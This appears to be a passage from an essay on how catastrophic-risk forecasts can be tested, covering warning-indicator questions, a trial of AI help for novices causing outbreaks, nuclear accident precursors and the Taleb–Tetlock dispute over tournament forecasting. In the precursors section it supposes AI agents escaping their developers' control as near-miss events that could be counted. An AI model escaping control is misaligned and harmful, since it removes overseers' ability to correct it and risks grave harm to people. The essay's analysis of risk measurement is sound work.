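The second question has unusually concrete criteria. For example, it resolves Yes if AI systems in some country prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms scored only 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025).

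The exact ranking means little, because there were only eight forecasters and some of their answers were snap judgements. The low scores are more informative. Even the best question would leave about 94% of the uncertainty unresolved, and its answer may not be known until 2050.

A high score also shows only that a forecaster expects to change her mind, not that she would be right to. When the 2030 questions resolve, graders can check how well she predicted the warning events and whether she revises her extinction forecast as she said she would. Suppose she gave an event a 10% chance and said she would quadruple her extinction forecast if it happened. If it happens and she finds a reason not to revise the forecast, her original reasoning deserves less trust. If she does quadruple it, her beliefs are consistent, but the link between the warning event and extinction is still untested.

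The laboratory trial of AI help for novices is a rare case in which forecasters learned the result of a warning indicator and were asked to forecast again. Before the results, the median forecast was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Parry and colleagues told 65 of the forecasters that models had not detectably helped the novices, then surveyed them again. Twenty-six lowered their forecasts, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%.

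Forecasters also said their median forecast would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% of people without them. They therefore treated the trial as evidence that could raise or lower their forecasts, as a coherent forecaster should.

Participants also agreed with each other more in the second survey than in the first, when the middle half of forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. But before the second survey they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results, so some of them may have just moved towards the group. Neither the exercise nor any realistic number of years without a catastrophe would show that 0.2% is closer to the truth than 0.3%.

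### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators have a more developed method based on near-accidents. When a US reactor has a serious fault, such as a failed backup generator, Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff use a model of the plant to calculate the chance that the fault would have led to core damage, in which the fuel overheats and may melt. If the chance is at least one in a million, they record the event as an accident precursor. Adding up these chances over many plants and years gives an estimated rate of core damage that draws on hundreds of events instead of one or two accidents.

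The first comparison with a real accident suggested that earlier risk models were too optimistic. A 1975 study for the Commission estimated that core damage would occur about once in 20,000 years of reactor operation. American plants had run for about 400 reactor-years when the core at Three Mile Island partly melted in 1979. At the predicted rate, the chance of such an accident by then was about 2%. The Commission's first study of precursors, in 1982, implied a rate dozens of times higher than the 1975 estimate, although the industry disputed its assumptions.

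Precursors can test part of a forecast of catastrophe. Suppose a risk model says that an AI agent escapes its developer's control once a year on average, and that each escape has a one in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. If six escapes happen in one year, the first number is almost certainly wrong, since a rate of one a year would produce six or more in only 0.06% of years. But six escapes without a catastrophe provide almost no evidence about the second number. Regulators have the same problem with nuclear reactors, but they can test pumps and generators separately, and they understand the physics that connects a fault to a meltdown. No one has a comparable model of the steps between an escaped agent and mass death.

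An AI version would also need developers to reliably report every near miss of a defined kind, along with how many hours their agents ran, so that a rise in use didn't look like a rise in danger. At present companies choose what to disclose, and OpenAI disclosed some of its most serious incidents months late. Someone independent would then have to estimate how close each incident came to disaster. Those estimates would go out of date much faster than those for reactors, because a failure that was harmless in one model could be dangerous in a more capable successor.

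### Does accuracy on yes-or-no questions matter?

All these tests depend partly on the idea that skill at forecasting ordinary events is useful when the danger is extreme. The statistician Nassim Taleb and colleagues attacked that idea in 2022. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, in *False Dichotomy Alert*, quote them as calling the research on superforecasters a "masquerade" that uses "sports-like" tournaments to assess extreme risks. Taleb and his colleagues think better forecasts of small changes are worthless if they miss the rare jump that causes nearly all the damage.

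A yes-or-no question doesn't measure how bad an event is. Suppose two forecasters both give a 1% chance that AI-enabled attacks will cost more than $10 billion next year. If that happens, one expects an average loss of $15 billion and the other expects $1.5 trillion. Their expected losses from such attacks are therefore $150 million and $15 billion, but they will get identical Brier scores on the question whatever happens. A government couldn't use those scores to decide which forecaster to listen to.

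Tetlock and colleagues reply that the research was meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that resolve soon, not to measure extreme risks. The organisers deliberately chose events that looked between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues also argue that appealing to caution doesn't remove the need for probabilities, because without some judgement of which dangers are plausible, anyone with a frightening story could veto any technology. Better probabilities could therefore help a government decide which warnings to act on, though the government would still have to choose how many false alarms to accept.

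Their illustration suggests the benefit shrinks in the cases that matter most for catastrophe policy. The figures come from hypothetical curves based roughly on tournament results.

| Share of real threats caught | False alarm rate, superforecasters | False alarm rate, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

A government willing to miss half of all threats would halve its false alarm rate by using superforecasters. A government that insisted on catching 99% would gain hardly anything, because it would respond to nearly every harmless warning whichever forecasters it used. This comparison assumes ordinary events. Tetlock and colleagues concede that their methods probably lose nearly all their value as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested how well they work on extreme risks.

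Taleb's objection seems right about what tournament scores measure, but it doesn't give a government another way to choose between warnings. Organisers can partly address it by asking about several levels of harm, as the 2022 tournament did with catastrophe and extinction. The experts' medians imply that about 30% of catastrophes would end in extinction, while the superforecasters' imply about 11%. Asking also about disasters that kill a thousand or a million people would show whether forecasters disagree mainly about how often disasters start or about how far they spread. Graders are also more likely to be alive to score forecasts of these smaller disasters.
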